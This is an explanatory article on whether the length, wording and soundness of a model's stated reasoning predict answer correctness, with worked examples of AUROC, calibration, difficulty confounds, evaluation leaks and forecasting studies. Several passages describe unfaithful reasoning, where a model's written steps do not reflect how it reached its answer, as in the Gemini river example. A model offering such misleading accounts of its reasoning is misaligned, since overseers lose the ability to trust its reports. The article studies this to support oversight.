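# Can the quality of a model's stated reasoning predict when its answers are right?

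## What is being predicted, and from what

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, usually gives reasons along with its answer. Stated reasoning is any text that a person or a model gives as the grounds for an answer. Researchers have started to look for features of this text (its length, its wording, the soundness of its steps) that correlate with correct answers. Psychologists were already doing this with the written justifications of human forecasters.

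A geography question illustrates the difficulty. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro. The model wrote that the river is in India, that the Salar is a salt pan in Argentina, and that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot be south of one in the Southern. It correctly answered No. Separately, they reversed the question, making the right answer Yes. The model again put both places in the right countries, but it wrote that two places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense, and it answered No again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered No 198 times to the original wording and 126 times to the reversed one.

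Someone who saw only the reversed question would have received five tidy numbered steps, correct facts about both places, and a wrong answer. They could check this answer on a map, but the example stands in for questions where the overseer (whoever has to decide whether to accept the answer) has no such way to check.

This kind of contradiction is also not typical. Across the models Arcuschin and colleagues tested, it appeared in almost none to 13% of question pairs. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic and OpenAI models 175 short, clear questions 20 times each, and the models held a single position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions. But an overseer can't rely heavily on consistency, since a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

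### Why not just check?

The direct way to judge an answer is against the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or, for a forecast, the eventual outcome, but often nobody has it yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as judging what a set of safety experiments implies about a new AI system. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts from a more everyday situation, in which a user reads an argument they could not have produced themselves and can't tell from reading it whether to accept the claim.

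The usual fallback is to check how reliable the author has been in the past, which works well when there is a track record. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes what the standard indicators of forecasting skill require. Past accuracy needs a track record, cognitive tests need a separate testing session, and measures of how people revise their forecasts need several forecasts over time. A score computed from the written explanation needs only one explanation, which may be all an overseer has when a newly released model is given an unfamiliar task.

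A reasoning score is a number assigned to a model's stated reasoning and meant to predict whether its answer is right. It can be very crude. One example is a count of hedges, the words and phrases that express doubt, such as "might" or "possibly". Another is a mark out of ten from a judge model, a language model that scores another author's answer or reasoning.

### Traces and rationales

"Reasoning" can refer to two different kinds of text. One is the trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, which much of the literature calls a chain of thought. Recent reasoning models mark off the trace with special tags, so *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) can treat a response as a sequence of reasoning sentences followed by a separate answer.

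A rationale is a short justification that a person or a model gives alongside an answer or forecast. One prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) requires a model to copy an answer from a supplied passage and then explain in one to three sentences why that answer follows. Because the model writes the answer first, the rationale cannot change it. A trace comes before the answer, so it could have affected the answer, though it may not have.

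Most commercial models hide their traces, so outsiders often see only rationales. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) tried using rationales as a substitute for traces. It gave a model an item and a human's rating of it, then asked for explanations of how someone could arrive at that rating. The model could presumably have done the same for a different rating, which suggests that a rationale can be only loosely connected to its answer.

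### Four things "good reasoning" can mean

Readers who call a piece of reasoning good may have any of four properties in mind, and these come apart all the time.

Persuasiveness is how convincing the text is. Many papers call this "plausibility", and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it so that a text can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. Validity means that the written steps are true and support the conclusion. Gemini's answer to the reversed question isn't valid, because its conclusion doesn't follow from the facts it gives about India and Argentina, even though those facts are true.

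Stated reasoning is faithful if the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define this in causal terms. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should actually depend on the steps, and the text should omit nothing that mattered. They also list soundness, meaning correct standards of reasoning. They say it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately, but a few lines later they call all their criteria jointly necessary. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) is clearer. It counts flawed but genuine reasoning as faithful, which correctly separates faithfulness from validity.

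Take a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Now suppose a model writes:

> The third side is 5 + 12 = 17 cm. The perimeter is therefore 34 cm.

If the model did add the legs, this text is faithful but invalid. If the model had instead recalled "30" from its training data and then written out a correct derivation with Pythagoras' theorem, the text would be valid but unfaithful. Barez and colleagues also describe a messier case, taken from earlier work by Arcuschin's group, in which a model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16 cm, then uses "the hypotenuse length of 13" in the sum without comment and gets the perimeter right. Because an invalid text can come with a right answer, a checker that marks down every false step will mark down some right answers.

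The remaining property is statistical association with being right, which belongs to a score across many answers and not to any single text. High-scoring texts come with right answers more often than low-scoring ones do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that explains each output by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Users would still do better with it, because they would trust the explanations that look better, and those accompany the correct outputs.

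Jacovi and Goldberg meant this as a warning to researchers who take users' improved performance as proof of faithfulness. But this absurd system is excellent for an overseer who only wants to know which outputs to trust, as long as the coincidence lasts. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee an association with correctness either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across its datasets and models.

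### Measuring the association

This literature often uses four measures. For a model's answers, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, while a forecast of 0.5 always gives 0.25.

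Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers marked 0.7 are right.

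Here are five invented answers, three of them right, each scored in three ways. Score B is Score A divided by ten, plus 0.9, so every Score B is above 0.9. Score C is the same for every answer.

| | Right? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Answer 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Answer 3 | no | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Answer 4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
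| Answer 5 | no | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Average score | 60% right | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Average Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with being right | | 0.63 | 0.63 | undefined |

The AUROC for Score A comes from comparing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in five of them (the exception is Answer 4, which scores lower than Answer 3), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half, so Score C gets 0.5. The correlation treats right as 1 and wrong as 0, and uses each number's difference from its column's average. Multiplying the paired differences and adding up the results gives 0.32. The squared differences are then summed for each column, and the square root of the product of the two sums is 0.50. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.63.

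Score B ranks the answers exactly as well as Score A but is badly calibrated. It implies that about 97% of the answers are right when 60% are. Its Brier score is worse than that of Score C, which is perfectly calibrated on these five answers but useless for choosing between them. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same strict order leaves AUROC unchanged, though it can change the Brier score.

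Five answers are far too few to judge calibration. The common method is to sort many answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. The result is called the expected calibration error. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence in 60 answers and gets 45 right (75%), and states 0.6 confidence in another 40 and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error is (60/100) × 0.15 + (40/100) × 0 = 0.09.

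Researchers disagree about which kind of measure to prefer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models' reported confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers usefully. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUROC is less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence matches how often the answers are right. The better choice seems to depend on the decision. An overseer with time to check ten answers out of a hundred only needs a ranking, but one deciding whether to act on a single answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, which a ranking doesn't show. Many reasoning scores aren't probabilities and have to be converted into them before anyone can assess their calibration.

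AUROC can also quantify the gap between persuasiveness and association. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6.

Question difficulty can distort any of these measures. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a Brier score example in which half the questions are coin tosses and the other half are about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who knows only those base rates averages about 0.149. One who predicts the rare events perfectly but still guesses on the coin tosses averages 0.125, so perfect forecasts on half the questions improve the score only slightly. Similarly, if easy questions tend to produce short, confident text, a reasoning score that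 favors such text will look predictive when it is only detecting easy questions.

A within-question comparison holds difficulty fixed by comparing several answers to the same question. Karvetski and colleagues do something close to this by subtracting each forecaster's Brier score from that of the recent crowd on the same question. If the crowd gave an event a probability of 0.6, the forecaster gave it 0.8 and it happened, the forecaster comes out ahead by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

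### One answer or one author

A reasoning score can be used to predict whether one answer is right (the item level) or how accurate the author is over many answers (the source level). The same method usually looks much more predictive at the source level. In the forecasting study by Karvetski and colleagues, the correlations were 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters over a season.

Most of that sort of difference can come from luck averaging out, and the clearest demonstration is about baseball. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, Abelson (1985) asked how much of the variation in whether a major-league batter gets a hit in a single turn at bat comes from differences in skill. The median guess among psychologists at Yale was 25%. Batters' true averages cluster around 0.270 with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so the variance due to skill is 0.025², or 0.000625. The total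 variance of a single hit-or-no-hit outcome is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197, so skill accounts for about a third of 1% of it.

The same arithmetic of his can be applied to a batter's average over 500 turns. The variance due to skill is still 0.000625, but the variance due to luck shrinks 500-fold, to about 0.0004, so skill now accounts for roughly 61% of the variance. Although the batters' skill hasn't changed, the correlation (the square root of that share) rises from 0.06 for a single turn to 0.78 for 500.

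Judging forecasters takes many questions for the same reason. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) estimates that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by about 0.1, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 for luck to be an implausible explanation.

So a score may reflect something real about the author even if its item-level correlation is weak. Such a score is somewhat useful for choosing which of several forecasters or models to rely on. It is much less useful to an overseer who has many answers from one model, because a source-level signal can't separate answers from the same source.

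The amount of luck to remove also depends on the task. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.1 will look bad one time in ten, when the unlikely event happens, and no reading of the rationale could have prevented that. Finding the perimeter of a triangle involves no such luck, so a reasoning score for mathematics could in principle reach an AUROC of 1. A modest item-level result is therefore more disappointing in mathematics than in forecasting.

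## How to test a reasoning score against known answers

A reasoning score is meant for answers that nobody can check yet, but we can only test it on questions with known answers. The test has five steps.

1. Collect questions with known answers. Have the model answer each one several times, keep the stated reasoning, and mark every answer right or wrong.
2. Score the reasoning without access to the true answers or the marks.
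3. Set some of the questions aside. Use the rest to settle everything adjustable about the score, such as which features it counts and how heavily.
4. Apply the finished score to the questions set aside, and compute its AUROC and (if it is a probability) its Brier score. If the score is supposed to work for any model, some of these answers should come from models that played no part in step 3.
5. Compute the same measures for cheap substitutes, such as the length of the text or the model's average accuracy on the topic.

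Holding out some questions for a final test matters because a researcher who tries enough features will find some that fit by luck. Someone who tests 20 useless, independent features on the same answers has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Testing a score on models that weren't used to fit it matters because models reason differently. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each reasoning trace was spent re-checking earlier steps. In most of the ten models they tested, more re-checking was associated with wrong answers, but in Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics it was associated with right ones. A score fitted only to the other models would have penalized Claude's better mathematics traces.

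### Short answers to easy questions

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to easy questions and 100 to hard ones. Its answers tend to be short on easy questions and long on hard ones, but within each group, short answers are right exactly as often as long ones.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 18 of 20 right (90%) |
| Hard questions | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) |
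| All questions | 80 of 100 right (80%) | 50 of 100 right (50%) |

In the bottom row, short answers look much more accurate than long ones. Scoring answers by brevity gives an AUROC of 0.66 over all 200 answers, but only 0.5, which is chance, when the easy and hard questions are scored separately.

The pooled gap can still help an overseer choose which answers to review. An overseer with time to review 100 of the 200 answers would find about 35 errors by picking at random, 50 by picking the long answers, and 60 by picking the answers to hard questions, if they could tell which questions were hard. But if the model gives two rival answers to the same question, one short and one long, the overseer has no reason to favor the short one.

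Real data can look a lot like this. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied token-level certainty, which is how strongly a model favours particular next words or word pieces. This comes from the model's internal probabilities and not from the text, but the statistical problem is the same. They sampled many responses per question from five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. One version of the certainty measure had an average AUROC of 0.80 when they pooled all the responses, but 0.58 when they compared only right and wrong responses to the same question.

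This doesn't show up in the pooled figure because so few of its comparisons are between answers to the same question. If a test has 200 questions with equal numbers of answers, only about 1 in 200 random pairs of answers come from the same question. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, about 99% of the right–wrong pairs came from different questions, so even a score that couldn't tell right from wrong answers to the same question could have had a pooled AUROC close to 0.8.

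A straightforward remedy is to report the within-question comparison separately. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) takes pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence. Feng and colleagues adapted this comparison for correlations. They collected 16 traces per question and marked each 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then subtracted the question's average score from each trace's score, and its average mark from each trace's mark. On a question that the model gets right 12 times out of 16, a right answer counts as +0.25 and a wrong one as −0.75. If the score is length and the traces average 5,000 characters, a trace of 3,000 characters counts as −2,000. The correlation between these differences can't come from some questions being harder than others. They used this method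 to test their main measure, the Failed-Step Fraction, which is the share of a trace's steps that belong to abandoned approaches.

Both methods have to drop every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since those contain no pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The test therefore covers only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. For Zhou and colleagues, this left 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question. On these, certainty was also worse at the easier task of identifying the questions on which a model does better, and its chance of ranking two questions correctly fell from 0.74 to 0.67.

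Another option is to group questions by difficulty and compare answers only within a group, which doesn't require repeated answers to each question. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this across nine benchmarks and four models, and the models' stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74. But any differences in difficulty that remain within a group still affect the result.

### Cheap substitutes

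Length is a good first comparison because it is easy to compute and often hard to beat. *HalluCXR* (2026) tried to predict which of a model's chest X-ray descriptions contain hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and two facts about the case raised it only to 0.858. Length may be predictive here only because longer descriptions make more statements, and so have more chances to include a false one.

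Length doesn't always predict correctness so well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared detectors of false answers on three sets of factual questions. For a Llama model, the length of a single response averaged 0.671, nearly matching one elaborate method at 0.678. Perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable the model finds its own text, reached 0.784. If a paper reports 0.67 for a new reasoning score without comparing it to length, the score may only be measuring length with more computation.

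A second substitute uses only the question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would be right from its internal activity after it had read the question but before it had written anything. Their predictions were more accurate than the model's stated confidence, and they could not have depended on its reasoning, because none existed yet. An overseer usually can't see a model's internal activity, but can use the model's average accuracy on the topic as a rough alternative.

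Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, shows how much a comparison with simple facts about the question can change a result. Kirin trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input, on the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be marked correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But two facts about each puzzle, the length of the prompt and the number of rules needed to solve it, reached 0.686 without using the model's reasoning. On 1,164 new puzzles, the probe scored 0.683, and token confidence plus six facts about the puzzle scored 0.681. Combining them all gave 0.734, but the improvement was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

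The probe's scores reflected some information beyond difficulty. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier based on which words appeared in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%, so the information was also in the visible text. That information seems to have been mostly about timing, because the probe did well when the wrong answer would come sooner than the right one (76%) and was near chance otherwise (52%). On grade-school mathematics, the probe's within-question result was 53%, indistinguishable from guessing.

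A score can also predict correctness merely by reflecting which answer the model gave. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which is about models that answer yes-or-no questions on brain scans, separates this part of a confidence score's success from the rest. Suppose a model says yes half the time, and always attaches a confidence of 0.9 to a yes and 0.7 to a no. If 80% of its yeses and 60% of its noes are right, its confidence has a correlation of 0.22 with being right, but it can't distinguish a right yes from a wrong yes. A reasoning score would have the same defect if the model simply wrote more fluently in support of one of the two answers.

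### Leaks

A leak is any way that information about the true answer gets into the score during the test but wouldn't in real use. Leaks are dangerous because they make results look better, which gives researchers little reason to look for them.

The most basic mistake is to show the scorer the correct answer. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model the question, the correct answer and another model's full output, and asked it which behaviours the trace showed. They used these labels to compute Behavioral Lift, the difference in accuracy between traces with and without a behaviour. The judge labelled confidence as matching the strength of the reasoning in 84.7% of traces with right answers and 0.6% of those with wrong answers. But a judge that has been shown that an answer is wrong is unlikely to call the confident reasoning behind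 it strong. The association also appeared when they compared traces on the same question, which controls for difficulty, but the judge had still seen the correct answer.

A judge model that can solve the problem can mark the reasoning according to whether the other model's answer matches its own. The results will be excellent on questions the judge can solve, but researchers will learn little about the rest, where an overseer most needs help. They can easily check for this by deleting the reasoning, having the judge mark the answers alone, and seeing how far AUROC falls. It also helps to report results separately for the questions the judge gets wrong on its own.

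Kirin's paper is unusually helpful on the other leaks because most of them occurred in earlier versions of the work, and Kirin lists them.

- **The answer was still in the text.** The probe's input stopped at the line announcing the final answer, and Kirin had described this as "strictly pre-answer". An audit of one set of 1,557 answers found that 871 (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion before that line.
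- **The true answer decided where the text stopped.** For mathematics problems, Kirin cut the text at the first appearance of the correct number, to keep that number out. But a trace that never reached the correct number then ran on to the final-answer line, so the position of the cut depended on the mark.
- **Training and test sets shared items.** Kirin had made several data rows from each item and split the rows at random, so near-copies of test rows ended up in training. With reasoning traces, a classifier could learn that traces about a particular puzzle are usually wrong, and then "predict" that more of them are. Splitting by question and not by answer prevents this.

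The marks can also be wrong. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, only 60.6% of the mathematics answers were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers with a readable result were correct. Many of the original errors were evidently answers cut off by the limit, so any score related to length would have predicted them well.

### Replacing or deleting the final answer

In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether a detector depends on the reasoning or only on the final answer. They ran eight detectors, seven existing ones and one of their own, on ten traces per question from each of five models. The questions came from four benchmarks, which covered tracking objects that people swap, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and claims about causes. The existing detectors mostly compare the ten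 responses with each other and treat disagreement as a sign of error.

Two changes to the traces test whether a detector depends on the reasoning. FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one and leaves the reasoning above it alone. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce an answer. Each response keeps its original label of right or wrong, so the detector still has to find the cases where the model was originally wrong. If it depends on the reasoning, it should do about as well as before, because the reasoning hasn't changed.

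Several detectors failed. One that counts how often the ten final answers match had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 under FORCE in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, which is inevitable when all ten answers are identical. RACE's result is more damaging because RACE is supposed to assess the consistency of the reasoning itself. With Google's Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC on the object-tracking questions was 0.76 under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE. On the science questions, the same model's traces gave 0.24 under FORCE, which means the ranking was mostly backwards, and 0.59 under REMOVE.

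Their own detector, TRACT, uses surface features of the ten traces, such as whether hedges become more common towards the end, how irregular the step lengths are and how much vocabulary the traces share. Its scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 under FORCE and were usually the same under REMOVE. Much of this stability, which Zollicoffer and colleagues count in TRACT's favour, results from its design, because it discards the steps that state the answer before computing anything.

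TRACT isn't fully stable either. On competition mathematics with Nvidia's Nemotron-30B, its AUROC was 0.76 on the unaltered traces, 0.67 under FORCE and 0.63 under REMOVE. It also gives all ten traces for a question a single score, so its AUROC compares different questions and may partly reflect their difficulty. REMOVE deletes only the formal announcement of the answer. Judging by the answers in Kirin's audit, many traces will have already stated their conclusion by then. In mathematics, the vocabulary that traces share near the end may well include their numerical answer.

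Zollicoffer and colleagues call their checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. A detector that fails under FORCE or REMOVE isn't assessing the reasoning, but passing doesn't show that it is, because it could be responding to almost anything else in the text.

An overseer who only wants to know which answers to trust has no reason to ignore whether the final answers match, though. When Zollicoffer and colleagues combined TRACT with a count of matching answers, its average AUROC rose for every model, by 0.03 to 0.20. Their headline gains are larger for four of the five models because they pair TRACT with whichever score did best on each benchmark, chosen after the fact. Agreement among answers is evidence that they are right, but it shouldn't count as evidence that someone has found a way to assess reasoning.

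### Too few errors

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so a model that is nearly always right makes any score hard to validate. Suppose a score has no relation to correctness. Its AUROC will still differ from 0.5 by luck, with a standard deviation of √((R + W + 1) / (12RW)), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers. (This assumes that the answers are independent and that no two have the same score.) For 1,000 answers, the formula gives these ranges:

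| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC of a useless score in 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 98% | 20 | 0.37 to 0.63 |

An AUROC of 0.6, about what human readers achieved in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, would be clear evidence of a real signal in the first two rows but could easily be luck in the last. When errors are rare, the formula is close to √(1 / (12W)), so extra right answers barely improve precision. The 98% model would need about 5,000 answers to match the precision of the 90% model with 1,000.

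In practice the uncertainty is often larger, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Kirin accounts for this with a bootstrap over questions, which draws whole questions at random with replacement, recomputes the result, repeats this many times, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of results. On the first 170 logic puzzles, with only about 19 wrong answers in the test set, internal states appeared to add 0.141 to the AUROC of surface features. The range was 0.004 to 0.290, from almost no improvement to a very large one. On 510 further puzzles, the gain was 0.095, with a range of 0.038 to 0.157.

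The mathematics problems were even less suitable for testing because the model got so few wrong. A set of 600 left 21 wrong answers for testing, below the minimum of 30 that Kirin had fixed in advance. Kirin then ran 2,000 more, which gave 85 wrong answers out of 1,907, but the test was still inconclusive about whether the internal states added anything to the prediction.

Within-question comparisons need even more data, because they can use only questions with both right and wrong answers. When Kirin gave the 1,164 logic puzzles to a second version of the model, only 74 qualified. The sample size for a source-level claim is the number of authors, so a study of five models has five data points, however many traces it collects.

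The usual way to get more errors is to ask harder questions, and Kirin's second set of puzzles used only the two hardest levels. But the model may make different kinds of mistakes on hard questions. For example, it might get lost in long derivations on hard questions but misread ordinary ones. A score validated on the hard questions could then miss the misreadings entirely, and the ordinary questions would produce too few errors to reveal this.

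## What forecasting tournaments show

Forecasting tournaments provide most of what is needed to test whether a reasoning score predicts accuracy. Many people give probabilities for the same questions and write down their reasons, and later events show how accurate they were. Nobody can look up the answers in advance, so someone reading the forecasts is in much the same position as an overseer judging a model's answer that can't be checked yet.

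The main example is the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In one question, forecasters estimated the chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December, one forecaster put the chance at 2%, writing that time was running out and that Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. The talks didn't resume, so the forecast had a Brier score of 0.0004.

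### Early studies of wording

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied 55,099 written justifications by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They ranked the users by Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions they chose, and compared the best 500 with the worst 500. The better forecasters wrote longer justifications, with more numbers, more statements of uncertainty, more quotations from outside sources and less emotional language. They also focused less on the present and future.

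Classifiers that saw only the text could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out everyone in the middle made this easier. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the groups were the best and worst 1,000, which included nearly all the users. One classifier used only each person's first justification to pick 100 likely good forecasters, and 67 of them were in the better half. Picking by the Brier score of that same first forecast found 62, and that score can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

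Zong and colleagues studied single forecasts, using 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share. They measured each error against the same analyst's usual errors, which let them compare each analyst's better and worse forecasts. Most of their classifiers separated the most accurate forecasts from the least accurate with 59% to 71% accuracy. But in these notes, uncertain language was associated with *worse* forecasts.

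They suggest that people are right more often when they are more confident than usual, even though good forecasters are less confident in general. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. Among the 19 analysts, those who expressed more uncertainty had somewhat smaller average errors, with a correlation of −0.24. With only 19 people, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.46 to be statistically significant by the usual threshold.

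Some of the result for single forecasts may also arise because some companies' earnings are harder to predict. The study divides each error by the company's actual earnings, so the errors become enormous when a company earns almost nothing. One analyst predicted earnings of $1.63 a share for Olin Corporation, which lost one cent a share, so the error was 164 times the actual figure. The less accurate notes contained more negative financial words, perhaps simply because they covered troubled companies whose earnings were hard for anyone to predict.

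In another early study, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues drew on psychological theories about good forecasting and looked for two habits. The first is using comparison classes, which means asking how often similar events have happened before. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote that Kim "goes to great lengths to get the attention of everyone in the room". Another began to use a comparison class by noting that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The second habit is dialectical complexity, which means weighing conflicting considerations. Words such as "however" are a sign of it.

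A classifier trained on 200 rationales detected comparison classes, and an existing automated tool measured dialectical complexity. In the ACE data, forecasters' average scores for the two habits correlated at .32 and .28 with their accuracy over a year. In a 2019 tournament, the correlations were .18 and .20. Length alone correlated at .12 in the 2019 data, so the two habits predicted accuracy modestly better than length, which is much easier to measure.

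Forecasters' reports of their own habits predicted accuracy less well than the classifier did. In the last year of ACE, forecasters ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Their ticks had a correlation of .15 with accuracy, compared with .33 for the classifier's classification of their text.

Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" predicted accuracy less consistently, with a correlation of .17 in the 2019 tournament but only .03 in ACE. This difference and the reversal among the financial analysts suggest that counting hedges is a poor general-purpose way to predict accuracy, at least for human writers.

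### Sixty patterns and one score

A language model may be able to detect when a forecaster has ignored the obvious evidence on the other side, which word lists can't do because they only find words such as "however". In their 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues wrote plain-language descriptions of 60 reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. For nearly all of them, they recorded in advance whether they expected the pattern to go with better or worse accuracy. For example, they expected worse accuracy with "Simplification Bias", which means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view.

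The study used the ACE data, which contain 424,764 rationales. Many are useless for the purpose, such as the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast", which appears over 37,000 times. The researchers kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales, half of which had 35 words or fewer.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the judge model, then read each question, forecast and rationale and scored every pattern 0 (no evidence), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (clear evidence). The scoring cost about $400, or less than a cent per rationale. Ten patterns turned up in fewer than 1% of rationales, so the researchers dropped them. One of the ten was breaking a problem into parts and estimating each part, which is standard advice for forecasters.

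The remaining 50 marks have to become one number. Ordinary linear regression would give each pattern a weight and choose the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. With 50 overlapping patterns, some of those weights would fit noise. The study used a variant called LASSO, which adds a charge for every weight. It minimizes

> sum of squared errors + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₅₀|)

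where each w is a pattern's weight and λ sets the size of the charge. If λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, a pattern keeps its weight only if it reduces the errors by more than the weight costs, and the rest drop to exactly zero. In the version for single forecasts, 19 of the 50 patterns kept a weight.

Karvetski and colleagues divided the questions into five groups to hold some out for testing. For each group, they chose λ and fitted the weights using only the other four groups, then scored the group's rationales with those weights.

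They fitted one set of weights to predict the accuracy of single forecasts and another to predict forecasters' accuracy over a season. These are some of the larger weights. The two columns use different accuracy scales, so comparing weights across them means little.

| Pattern | What the judge model looks for | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The reasons fit the stated probability | +0.023 | +0.046 |
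| Inevitable or Impossible | The outcome is inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Timing | The time left affects the forecast | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Teaming Agree | Agreement with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Extreme Confidence | The event "will" or "will not" happen | −0.019 | 0 |
| Confirmation Bias | Evidence for the favored outcome only | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Speculative Terms | Speculation with "could" or "might" | −0.007 | −0.008 |
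| Simplification Bias | A complex situation made too simple | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | The reasons don't fit the probability | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Inside View | No use of past events or precedent | 0 | −0.027 |

Each weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern's mark rises by one standard deviation. For single forecasts, accuracy is the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd. A rationale with average marks on every pattern has a predicted accuracy of −0.045, slightly worse than the crowd. If its marks for Extreme Confidence and Confirmation Bias are each one standard deviation above average instead, its predicted accuracy is −0.045 − 0.019 − 0.010 = −0.074.

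The weights in the table don't translate directly into advice on how to forecast. Extreme Confidence and Inevitable or Impossible describe very similar language, yet their weights have opposite signs. When two patterns overlap this much, each weight depends on the presence of the other. Statistical reasoning has a low weight (0.001 in both versions), but base rates may still be useful, since other patterns may already capture the same rationales.

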